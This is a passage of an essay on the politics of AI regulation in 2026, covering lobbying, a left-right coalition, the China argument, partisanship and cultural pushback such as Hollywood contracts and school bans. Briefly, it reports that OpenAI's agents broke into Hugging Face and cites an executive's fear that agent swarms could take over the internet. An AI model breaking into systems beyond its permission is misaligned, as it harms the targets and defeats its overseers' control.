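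Measures that rival companies all support deserve the closest attention, because officials may hear no objection from anyone with equal technical knowledge. These could include a voluntary agreement or a narrow definition of harm. Reporters and legislators do hear both sides when OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about a bill.

### Remedies and their record

Disclosure is the most widely used remedy. US law requires lobbyists to file quarterly reports listing their clients, their spending and the bills they work on. These reports show that Anthropic's lobbying spending more than doubled between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, but disclosure hasn't prevented lobbying from growing. Lobbyists don't have to report how much they spent on each bill, whether they supported it or what wording they asked for. Requiring them to disclose the amendments they propose would be more useful for detecting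 capture than another spending total.

Restrictions on moving from government to industry have had limited success. Former US senators can't lobby Congress for two years and former House members can't for one, but companies can hire them immediately as advisers. The restrictions reduce direct contact with former colleagues, but companies still want to hire people who understand government.

Governments can also pay for their own experts. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science, and received hundreds of reports from it before ending its funding in 1995. Legislators then had to rely more on outsiders, including companies. Britain set up a government institute in 2023 that employs researchers to test AI models. This makes the government less dependent on what companies say, although the institute has relied on companies for voluntary access.

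Consumer advocates are public officials who represent ordinary people in regulatory proceedings. They partly solve Olson's problem, because households get a lawyer at the hearing without having to organize. Most states have them for electricity. In Indiana, the Office of Utility Consumer Counselor can argue against a rate increase on behalf of Ruth and every other customer. The state commission still decides, and politicians can cut an advocate's budget. *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, edited by Carpenter and Moss, covers agencies that regulate subjects from drugs to transportation, and finds that checks on industry influence had kept capture far from complete.

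Birhane and colleagues propose binding rules for contact between governments and the AI industry, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. A public advocate on AI could work alongside such rules, but it would need formal proceedings where it could present evidence. A utility commission holds such proceedings before it changes electricity rates, but the White House can make a voluntary agreement with companies without a public hearing.

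## The left-right coalition and the arguments that divide it

On September 15, 2026, union presidents, parents, religious leaders and politicians met in Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly, a day of speeches in favor of stronger controls on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist who sides with the Democrats, spoke first. Steve Bannon, the strategist behind Donald Trump's 2016 victory, then praised Sanders for doing "a great job of summarizing the risk." *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the two disagreed about what to do next. Sanders wanted Congress to act, but Bannon thought a law would take too long and preferred executive action by Trump, who had called fears of AI a hoax the day before.

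### Who belongs to the coalition

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, organized the assembly. In March it had published 33 principles for what it calls the pro-human movement, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). More than 900 people and 313 organizations have signed the principles, titled *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The signers include Bannon; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio; and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists faith groups, conservative media voices, labor unions and progressive organizations among the supporters.

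On the left, Sanders has proposed the most sweeping laws. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of large AI data centers until Congress passed laws to require government approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses and share the industry's wealth. New data centers would then have to create union jobs, keep electricity bills down and avoid worsening climate change. Unions want workers to help decide how employers use AI. The consumer group Public Citizen wants what it calls a crackdown on AI and large technology companies.

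On the right, Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley came to favor regulation partly through talking with parents whose children had come to harm after using chatbots. Hawley's *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026) begins with hundreds of people packing a school gymnasium in Festus, Missouri, for a city council meeting. His bills cover chatbots for minors, electricity costs, reports on jobs affected by AI, personal data, safety evaluations and legal liability. Conservative family groups such as the Institute for Family Studies also want rules to protect children and oppose federal attempts to cancel state laws.

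The groups that fear losing control of AI don't belong to either side. The Future of Life Institute wants a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports building it. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence permanently (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations.

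### Where their demands meet and where they conflict

The table compares demands from the left and the right. The right isn't unanimous, since Hawley wants much more regulation than most Republican leaders do.

| Issue | On the left | On the right | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Safety rules for chatbots | Safety rules for chatbots | Strong |
| Jobs | Prevent displacement, share AI's wealth | Hawley wants companies to report AI's effects on jobs | On the problem more than the remedy |
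| State powers | Repeal Trump's order against state AI laws | Hawley and family groups also oppose blocking state laws | Strong, though Trump disagrees |
| Electricity bills | Data centers must not raise them | Hawley would make data centers supply their own power | Strong |
| Bias | Civil rights rules for AI used in hiring and lending | Many suspect these rules of imposing liberal views | Weak |
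| Speech | Limits on deceptive AI content in elections | Protection against censorship | Partial |
| Unions | More collective bargaining, union jobs at data centers | Few Republicans want stronger unions | Weak |
| Climate | No data centers that worsen climate change | Rarely part of the case against AI | Weak |
| International agreements | Seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence | Most Republican voters want the United States to act alone | Weak |

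The declaration keeps its broad support by leaving out most of the subjects in the lower half of the table. It covers free speech and child safety but never mentions unions, discrimination, climate or international agreements. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, endorsed only "the spirit" of the principles through its technology institute. It then published a supplement with eight demands, including stronger labor rights, copyright protection and civil rights for workers. The coalition could probably stay together behind a bill on chatbots, but it might split over one tied to union jobs.

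Rules against AI bias already divide people who agree on much else. In his December 2025 executive order, Trump complained that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI to give false answers. Supporters of that law wanted to stop software from unfairly denying people jobs and loans. A bill requiring companies to test their models could lose votes on the right if the tests cover discrimination, or on the left if they don't.

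Even agreement on data centers has limits. In February, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed making data centers provide their own power (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs*, 2026). After the midterms, Hawley called for a moratorium. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) names several possible allies, but most had supported something narrower. Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican who has since lost his bid for re-election, backed local moratoria, and Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, backed one for Georgia. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that a coalition demanding accountability isn't the same as one "prepared to halt construction nationally." A national halt would also take the decision away from towns that want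 a data center.

Working together can anger supporters in each camp. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) attacked Sanders and the union leaders Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten for sharing a platform with the "fascist right," including Amy Kremer, who organized the rally before the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. Bannon has set aside disagreements with progressives over immigration because he considers AI the "defining issue" of the future, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*. Few of their followers may consider AI that important. In a September poll for a new group founded by Alex Bores, AI ranked last among 13 issues voters cared about, Gold reported. Such voters may welcome an alliance on AI but are unlikely to forgive their senator for compromising on immigration to get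 it.

### The argument from China

The best argument against slowing down is that the United States can't slow AI development worldwide by itself. If AI brings military and economic power, American restraint could leave that power with the Chinese government without making the technology safer. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, told CNN that Congress would "lose the race to China" if it rushed to regulate.

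How much this matters depends on the length of the delay:

$$\text{new lead} = L - D_{US} + D_{C}$$

Here *L* is the current American lead in months, *D_US* is the delay that a rule causes in the United States and *D_C* is any delay in China. If the lead is eight months, a one-month audit leaves the United States seven months ahead. A two-year halt leaves it 16 months behind, unless China slows down too. The argument is therefore strong against a long halt in one country and weak against an audit. It also assumes that a lead is valuable in itself, which may not be true if the leading country loses control of what it builds.

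Supporters of a halt have tried to answer this by adding measures to slow China. The proposed ban on artificial superintelligence would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. The data center bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. That could slow China, but it would also apply to allies without such laws, and China could make more of its own chips. Trump answers that China's president, Xi Jinping, has no intention of impeding AI. But China does regulate AI, and has required security reviews of many public chatbots since 2023.

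Voters in both parties usually choose caution even when pollsters mention that it could slow AI development. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness, which had little reason to want this answer. In a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, 75% of each party preferred a careful approach over a race to build extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which made that option hard to reject.

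These polls measure people's preferences, but not how much the China argument changes them. America's New Majority Project came closer to measuring that by asking questions before and after presenting the argument, but everyone in that poll heard it, so some of the change could have come from asking twice. A proper experiment would compare Democrats and Republicans who heard the argument with others who did not.

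### Growth and inevitability

Trump has called AI and data centers the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History." The strongest argument from growth is that delay harms people, such as patients waiting for a drug that AI could have helped discover. Delay also has economic costs for people with no interest in AI. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), stocks slipped on the Monday after AI executives called for a slowdown, because investors expected lower demand for chips and construction materials. In a post quoted by Solender, Trump complained that Google wanted to build a massive plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get.

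Critics reply that growth can leave many people worse off. Sanders wants the public to share the gains, and Hawley wants companies to pay for the power they use, which would still let them build. Voters have also grown more doubtful that AI will help the economy. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the share who thought it would probably hurt the economy rose from 37% to 46% in polls by Data for Progress, a progressive firm that Public Citizen cites. Only 28% thought it would help.

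Some argue that AI will arrive whatever the law requires, so people should prepare for it. This is hard to dismiss for software that thousands of people can copy and run on their own computers. It is less convincing for the largest models, since few companies can afford the data centers needed to train them. Also, a technology that exists doesn't have to be used. A hospital can choose not to replace a nurse with software, and a union contract could forbid the replacement. For this reason, the AFL-CIO's supplement warns supporters not to "concede to the notion that AI adoption is inevitable."

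Many people want AI development to slow down but expect to have to adapt to it. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll, 66% agreed that AI development needed to slow down, and 76% thought people needed to keep up with its advances. If both questions went to the same people, at least 42% must have agreed with both. Learning to use a chatbot for work is therefore poor evidence that someone has accepted the industry's plans.

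### The "hoax" argument

RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes September 14 posts in which Trump called himself the "Hoax Buster" and dismissed the idea "that Robots will be marching into our Cities." Trump also compared fears about AI to warnings about climate change. He blamed Democrats for the panic and grouped it with the Russia investigation and two impeachments, according to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks has spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated campaign tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI.

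A more careful skeptic could argue that estimates of the risk of AI destroying civilization rest on judgment, since there are no past cases to measure. The people giving the warnings may gain attention, donations or rules that burden their rivals, and a prediction with no date can never be proven wrong. These are good reasons to ask for evidence, but they don't show that anyone is lying.

The word "hoax" also covers claims with very different levels of support. Whether AI will kill everyone is uncertain, but OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. People can want rules against a repeat without accepting any theory about the distant future. Trump's conduct was also less dismissive than the posts. Fifteen days after them, AI companies signed the White House Accord, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that the only guardrail AI requires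 is a strong and smart president.

### Present harms and catastrophe

Critics of AI have long disagreed about which dangers deserve attention. In 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors argued that the Future of Life Institute's pause letter distracted from harms already happening, including the exploitation of workers and the spread of fake media. Critics who share this view also say that talk of superintelligence makes companies' products sound more powerful than they are. People who stress catastrophe reply that society can correct a biased hiring program after discovering it, but might never recover from losing control of a much more capable system.

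Worries about an AI catastrophe could crowd out immediate harms in people's minds or on legislators' schedules. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the first possibility in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments, they showed different news headlines about AI to a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. A few headlines influence people much less than months of news coverage, but the result is evidence against the simplest version of the crowding-out argument.

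States passed many more chatbot laws than frontier AI laws while warnings about AI catastrophe were growing, so those warnings evidently didn't prevent action on present harms, even though legislatures have limited committee time. Concern about catastrophe may be more likely to crowd out present harms within a single bill. The California and New York laws on frontier AI, for example, define catastrophic risk too narrowly to cover many small frauds.

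The coalition has mostly dealt with the dispute by listing both kinds of danger. The declaration demands both a ban on superintelligence and tests of whether chatbots worsen suicidal thoughts. At the assembly, two parents described their children's conversations with chatbots before the children killed themselves, the actress Ashley Judd spoke about AI's bias against women, and other speakers discussed automated weapons. Ruth, the Indiana bookkeeper, could support the chatbot tests without having an opinion about superintelligence.

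The public may not separate the two concerns as sharply as the experts do. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, in which 58% opposed building superintelligent AI and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. Far fewer adults see a high risk of extinction, so some of the opposition probably comes from worry about jobs or distrust of the people who would own superintelligent AI.

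### Executives who warn while they build

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and for laws on transparency and outside audits. He cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the Hugging Face attack, and worried that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, whose companies compete with Anthropic, quickly supported the essay, but all three companies continued to build AI.

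Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. One answer is that a company may want a rule that binds its rivals too. The table shows invented payoffs for one company, where higher numbers are better.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| The company races | 4 | 1 |

The company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. But if both race, each gets only 1, when each could have had 3 if both had slowed down. A law that takes 2 points from anyone who races makes slowing down the better choice either way. An executive in this position can sincerely ask for a law while refusing to slow down alone. But an executive who only wants to look responsible could say the same thing, knowing that Congress is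 unlikely to act.

Past statements fit either reading. The findings of Sen. Bernie Sanders's data center bill quote Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as supporting a pause if other companies and countries joined. In a letter, Sanders also quoted promises by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to stop in certain circumstances whatever their rivals did, and accused the companies of breaking them. The promises depended on the companies' own assessments of danger, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies broke them.

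Sanders called the September pledges "a start, but it's not enough." Bannon said more harshly that the executives wanted the public to bear the risk, including the cost of any bailouts, while they kept the profits. Both still benefited from the warnings. Sanders can quote the heads of the largest AI companies in a bill, which makes it harder for opponents to claim that people who don't understand the technology invented the danger.

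Warnings about AI can increase both support for rules and distrust of the people giving the warnings. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by Newsweek, 74% of adults said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies and 91% said the country should set safety guardrails for AI, so at least 65% held both views. Someone who thinks Altman is dishonest has an extra reason to want outside inspections.

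The poll doesn't show that the warnings caused either opinion. Distrust of AI companies was already common in Pew's surveys of 2024 and February 2026. The September calls also didn't visibly change opinion about the pace of AI. Less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, AP-NORC found that almost the same share of people thought it was too fast as Pew had found in February. An experiment could separate the effects by attributing the same warning to an executive for some participants and to an independent scientist for others.

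### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

Leaders of both parties have started to use AI as an issue against each other. Trump blames Democrats for alarm about AI, and Democrats campaigned against Republicans over data centers. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* accuses Republicans of voting in May 2025 to stop communities from restricting data centers. The vote was on an enormous budget bill that included the moratorium on state AI laws, so it is weak evidence of what each member thought of data centers. It is also debatable whether a ban on regulating AI systems would have covered local zoning. But the accusation is useful in a campaign because it turns a complaint shared by voters in both parties into a reason to vote against Republicans.

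Jon Husted's Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill on data centers' power costs, shows how these divisions can get in the way of a law. Newsweek reports that Trump would have signed it. Senators blocked it before the midterms, and Husted's office blamed the Democrats. Democrats may have wanted a stronger bill, or they may have wanted to deny a Republican in a close race a success to advertise.

Other evidence suggests that cooperation will continue. Hawley responded to the Republicans' losses by urging the party to restrict data centers while it still held the Senate. Johnson accepts that Congress may "potentially" need to set guardrails. A Republican is helping to lead the SAFE AI Act, and Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have a joint bill requiring an off switch in AI systems. Preemption also divides Republicans from their president. Sen. Brian Schatz's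 office announced a bill by six senators to repeal Trump's order against state AI laws. In a November 2025 poll for the Institute for Family Studies, 43% of Trump voters opposed putting preemption in a defense bill, while 25% supported it.

AI is becoming a partisan issue faster among national leaders than among voters or in local politics. This shift has gone further on data centers than on frontier AI, because Democrats can now point to election results. Sanders wrote after the midterms that there were "no more excuses" and that "Democrats must deliver."

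Adoption by one party would help the cause of regulation in some places and hurt it in others. The chance that a bill becomes law is roughly

$$P(\text{law}) = P(\text{vote}) \times P(\text{passes} \mid \text{vote}) \times P(\text{signed} \mid \text{passes})$$

The next table uses invented numbers to compare Congress in 2027 with a state where Democrats hold the governor's office and the legislature.

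| Where, and whose cause it is | Leaders hold a vote | Bill passes | Executive signs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, some support in both parties | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Congress, a Democratic cause | 80% | 10% | 25% | 2% |
| Democratic state, some support in both parties | 20% | 80% | 80% | 13% |
| Democratic state, a Democratic cause | 80% | 90% | 90% | 65% |

Party leaders give their own causes more time, money and attention, which AI bills have usually lacked. In a state that one party controls, that may be enough to pass a bill. In Congress, Democrats will still need Republican votes, and a Republican who helps them could face an angry president and a primary challenge. Different numbers could reverse the first two rows, for example if enough voters were angry that Republicans felt they had to vote for a Democratic bill.

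In the longer term, a partisan fight might change Republican voters' minds about AI itself. Party leaders can probably shift voters' views on superintelligence more easily than their views on data centers. Supporters of frontier AI rules therefore have more to lose from such a fight than opponents of data centers do, and more reason to keep people like Hawley and Bannon visibly involved.

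## Changes in culture, work and schools without new law

Americans have taken up chatbots quickly without coming to like AI. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) found that 49% of adults use them, up from 33% in 2024, but only 16% expect AI to have a positive effect on society. Even if all of those optimists used chatbots, at least two-thirds of users would not expect a positive effect.

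Pew changed its question between the two surveys, but this probably doesn't explain the increase. In 2024 it asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and in 2026 it asked whether they "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and stopped could say yes to the first question and no to the second, so the new wording should have lowered the figure.

### Why people use what they distrust

The simplest reason is that chatbots are useful. Gottfried and colleagues found that 61% of users say chatbots help their productivity. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) found that nearly everyone who asks chatbots about health finds the information helpful. Fewer users seem to enjoy chatbots, with 36% enjoying them a great deal or a fair amount and 25% little or not at all.

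One person who refuses to use a chatbot also achieves very little. If Ruth, the invented bookkeeper, gave hers up, she would lose the time it saves her, and the company that makes it would not notice. Olson's free-rider problem therefore applies to customers as well as campaigners.

Employers are another reason. Gallup (2026) surveyed 23,717 employees in February and found that 41% worked for an organization that had adopted AI, and 28% used it at least a few times a week. Some of this use is for show. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees exaggerate how much AI has helped them, even when it slows them down.

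Many of these workers expect others to get the benefits. In a survey by Ipsos and Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive advocacy group, 51% said AI at work would only or mostly benefit owners and executives, and 6% said the same of workers. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) also reports that two-thirds expected AI to make work worse. The group has an interest in that answer, and the question offered only two broad outcomes. But 3 in 10 respondents used AI at work every week, close to Gallup's figure, so the sample doesn't look unusual.

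Some AI is hard to avoid. Search engines put AI summaries above their results, and 60% of adults told Pew they read them, while another 10% weren't sure whether they had. In a survey led by King's College London, 42% of participants said they had started limiting their chatbot use because of privacy concerns, and participants complained that they couldn't opt out at work, according to The Star's *US survey shows workers lukewarm about AI without clear rules* (2026). Total use can therefore grow while many people try to cut back.

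In Pew's survey, 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used chatbots, even though Democrats were more pessimistic about AI. Use varied far more by age and income. Two-thirds of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over, and 66% of upper-income adults did, compared with 41% of lower-income adults.

Half of adults still don't use chatbots, and only 20% of these non-users think they are at least somewhat likely to try one within a year. If that entire 20% started and no current users stopped, use would reach about 59%. But few non-users appear to be boycotting AI companies, judging by their answers to Pew. Their most common major reason for not using chatbots is lack of interest (60%), followed by privacy concerns (54%) and doubts about accuracy (45%).

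### What would count as a change

Disapproval can still change behavior in ways that would not show up in a national figure for chatbot use. The table lists five of these ways and the evidence that would show each is happening.

| Route | How it works | Evidence that it is working |
|---|---|---|
| Social stigma | People avoid AI because others would think less of them | They use it less when others will find out |
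| Professional norms | Members of a profession treat some uses as improper | Members follow the norm even when AI would save them time |
| Contracts | Workers refuse to work without limits on AI | Employers drop a plan or pay more because of a clause |
| Purchasing | Customers leave, or pay extra for work made without AI | Sales change once customers know which products use AI |
| Institutional rules | A school, publisher or platform restricts AI itself | Use falls more there than at similar institutions without the rule |

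A poll in which people say they want less AI is not on the list, because it costs nothing to say so.

### Whether people mark down AI's work

Researchers can measure stigma by showing everyone the same work and telling a random half that AI made it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, reports 16 such experiments on creative writing, with more than 27,000 participants. On average, people rated the writing 6.2% lower when they believed AI had produced it, enough to lower a story's score from 7 out of 10 to about 6.6.

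In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain responded to labels on news headlines. Participants rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. Many participants assumed that "AI-generated" meant no human had been involved, so part of the effect may come from a misunderstanding.

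People also think less of colleagues who use AI. In four experiments reported in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found that participants considered workers who got help from AI lazier and less competent than workers who got other kinds of help. Workers expected this, which gave them a reason to hide their AI use. Evaluators who often used AI themselves were less harsh.

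The penalty on creative writing didn't fade between March 2023 and June 2024, when Raj and colleagues studied it. Much of the growth in chatbot use came later, so the penalty may have changed since. If frequent users judge AI less harshly, we would expect it to shrink as use spreads, but growing pessimism among young adults could have the opposite effect. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with the same texts every year, and they could also compare Democrats with Republicans.

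Stigma doesn't seem to keep many people away from chatbots. In Pew's survey, 3% of non-users called fear of being judged a major reason for not using them, and 11% called it a minor one. The employees who exaggerate AI's help show that social pressure in some offices favors using it. A buyer may also not mind a 6% lower rating if the AI version costs half as much.

### What Hollywood's unions won

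Screenwriters and actors have won some of the most specific limits on AI of any workers. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) began a strike on May 2, 2023, that lasted almost five months. AI was central to its negotiations, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*. Fortune (2023) reported that the studios had said it was too early to discuss AI and preferred to wait until 2026.

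Under the contract that ended the strike, AI is not a writer. According to WGA's *Know Your Rights* (2026), this means a studio can't give a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay only the rewrite fee, because the contract treats the person as the first writer. Studios also can't require writers to use AI, and must tell them if any material they receive contains AI's work. The rewrite clause is probably the most important, because it removes much of the saving from generating a first draft with AI.

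A professional norm against using AI supports the WGA contract. The contract lets writers use AI if the studio agrees, but one writer quoted in LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* said, "Every writer I know loathes it." That is one person's impression, and Reif and colleagues' results suggest that writers who use AI might not mention it.

The 2023 contract left studios free to train AI on scripts they own. In 2026, the guild won a right to written notice when a company licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system. It can ask to discuss payment, according to WGA (2026), but it can't block the license. The two sides reached this deal in about three weeks without a strike, as WTOP's *Screenwriters overwhelmingly approve a 4-year contract with Hollywood studios* (2026) reports. Although AI directly threatens writers' jobs, the guild's main gain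 was in health insurance, with at least $321 million for its health fund.

In 2025, Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress," alarmed members of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union. In 2026, people expected the union to demand what became known as the Tilly Tax, under which a producer who used a synthetic performer would pay into a fund whatever a human would have earned. If an actor costs $10,000 and a synthetic performer costs $2,000, the payment would raise the cost of the synthetic performer to $12,000, which is $2,000 more than the actor.

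The studios refused, and the union instead accepted the terms that TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* describes. A studio may replace a union actor with a synthetic performer only if this brings "significant additional value," and it must first notify the union and bargain. If they can't agree, an arbitrator can award damages larger than the actor's pay. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value," but the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argued that the uncertainty itself deters studios. A dispute would take about a month, which could be expensive for a production with a fixed schedule.

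SAG-AFTRA members approved the contract with 91.4% of the vote, but turnout was 19.3%, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. Fewer than 18% of eligible members voted for it. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026) reports that actors have given up the right to strike over AI until 2030. If synthetic performers improve quickly, the union will have to rely on arbitrators.

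Advertisers accepted stricter terms than the film studios did. Under the 2025 commercials contract, they must get a performer's consent to train AI on the performer's data, and must pay one and a half times the session fee when they use a digital replica to generate a performance. SAG-AFTRA says the contract also removes the economic advantage of using synthetic performers.

These contracts have changed what employers may do and what it costs them. It is harder to show that the contracts have prevented any use of AI, because studio sources told TheWrap that synthetic performers were still hypothetical for them.

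### AI music that few people play

Deezer, a French music streaming service, has changed its product more visibly by labeling AI-generated tracks and leaving them out of its recommendations. It began detecting these tracks in January 2025. The number uploaded each day rose from about 10,000 to almost 75,000 by April 2026, or 44% of all uploads. By the summer it was nearly 90,000, more than half of uploads on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

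Hardly anyone listens to them. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) puts their share of streams at 1% to 3%, and says that 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. The fraud mostly consists of automated plays meant to collect royalties. If *s* is the share of all streams that go to AI tracks and *f* is the fraudulent part, then

$$\text{genuine share} = s \times (1 - f)$$

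With *f* at 0.85, real listeners account for between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

Deezer doesn't recommend AI tracks, so listeners rarely come across them, and most new songs by humans get few plays too. The low number of plays therefore doesn't show how much people dislike AI music. A fair test would be to recommend AI and human tracks equally often and label them for only some listeners. On Spotify, a much larger rival, AI bands have drawn millions of streams without telling listeners how they made the music, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026).

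Many people can't act on their disapproval because they don't know what they are hearing. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer, and 80% wanted labels on all AI music, including songs that AI only helped to make. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Deezer's data showed that 57% of people had some.

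Deezer plans to go further before the end of 2026 by adding a switch that removes AI music from a user's searches (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). The company has business reasons besides public opinion. Fraudulent streams take royalties from real musicians, and a small service needs something to set it apart from Spotify. But the labels and the switch would be weak selling points if customers didn't mind AI music.

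### Schools

The two largest US school districts restricted students' use of generative AI in September 2026. Education Week reported that New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of every age. Neither district needed a state or federal AI law to act. Both cities vote heavily Democratic, but two districts are too few to show that Democratic areas restrict AI more.

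The bans directly limit what companies can sell to two very large customers. Their effect on students is less certain, because students can still use chatbots at home. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare homework and test results under the bans with those in similar districts that allow AI.

The evidence on learning supports a narrower rule. In November, Education Week described a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. A school could reasonably forbid AI-written essays and still allow an AI tutor. The bans may reflect parents' and teachers' worries more than the research findings.

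### Credit in mathematics

Mathematicians have adopted AI and now disagree about who deserves credit for its results. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. Anthropic nevertheless lists its model Claude as an author, and OpenAI signs papers under its company name.

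Disclosure of AI use, rather than refusal to use it, has become the norm. Disclosure is easier to follow because authors can still use AI. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, declared that AI companies were harming the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark. The next month, OpenAI released another major proof. The outside experts who checked it accepted the mathematics but said the company hadn't properly credited the earlier human work behind it. Mathematicians can set rules for their own journals, but AI companies can publicize their proofs without publishing in one.

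### "Human-made" labels and boycotts

Some sellers hope customers will pay for products made without AI. In January 2025, the Authors Guild started a "Human Authored" certification for books, which relies mainly on authors' own declarations. The experiments on labels suggest such a mark could help a little, but it becomes less useful if dishonest authors claim it too. Only sales figures for similar books with and without the mark would show whether it affects which books readers buy.

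In April 2025, the chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo announced that it would be "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Angry users said they were deleting the app. In the next quarter, Duolingo still had 40% more daily users than a year earlier, but this was at the low end of its forecast, and the chief executive partly blamed the backlash. The boycott probably slowed the company's growth somewhat, but not enough to make it give up AI.

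### Which changes reached the product

Deezer's labels are the clearest case of a company changing its product. The Hollywood contracts come next, since they changed the price and terms of using AI, and the school bans closed off part of a market. The mathematicians' declarations and the Duolingo boycott have changed companies' behavior much less, although they may have made executives choose their words more carefully.

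The difference seems to depend on whether opponents can withhold something the company needs. Studios need scripts, and an AI musician needs a streaming service to reach listeners. OpenAI doesn't need a mathematician's approval to publish a proof, and Duolingo can do without its angriest users. How strongly people feel matters less, since mathematicians and Duolingo's users also felt strongly.

Most American workers have no union contract that limits how their employer uses AI, as the screenwriters' contract does. Only about one in ten employees belongs to a union, and few of those unions have negotiated such limits. A bookkeeper whose employer decided to give her work to software could usually only complain or quit.

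## Earlier technologies that met public opposition

Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026) cites the Luddites as a futile backlash and nuclear power as a case where protest helped slow adoption. Genetically modified crops and social media are also useful comparisons, because governments facing similar public doubts about them acted very differently.

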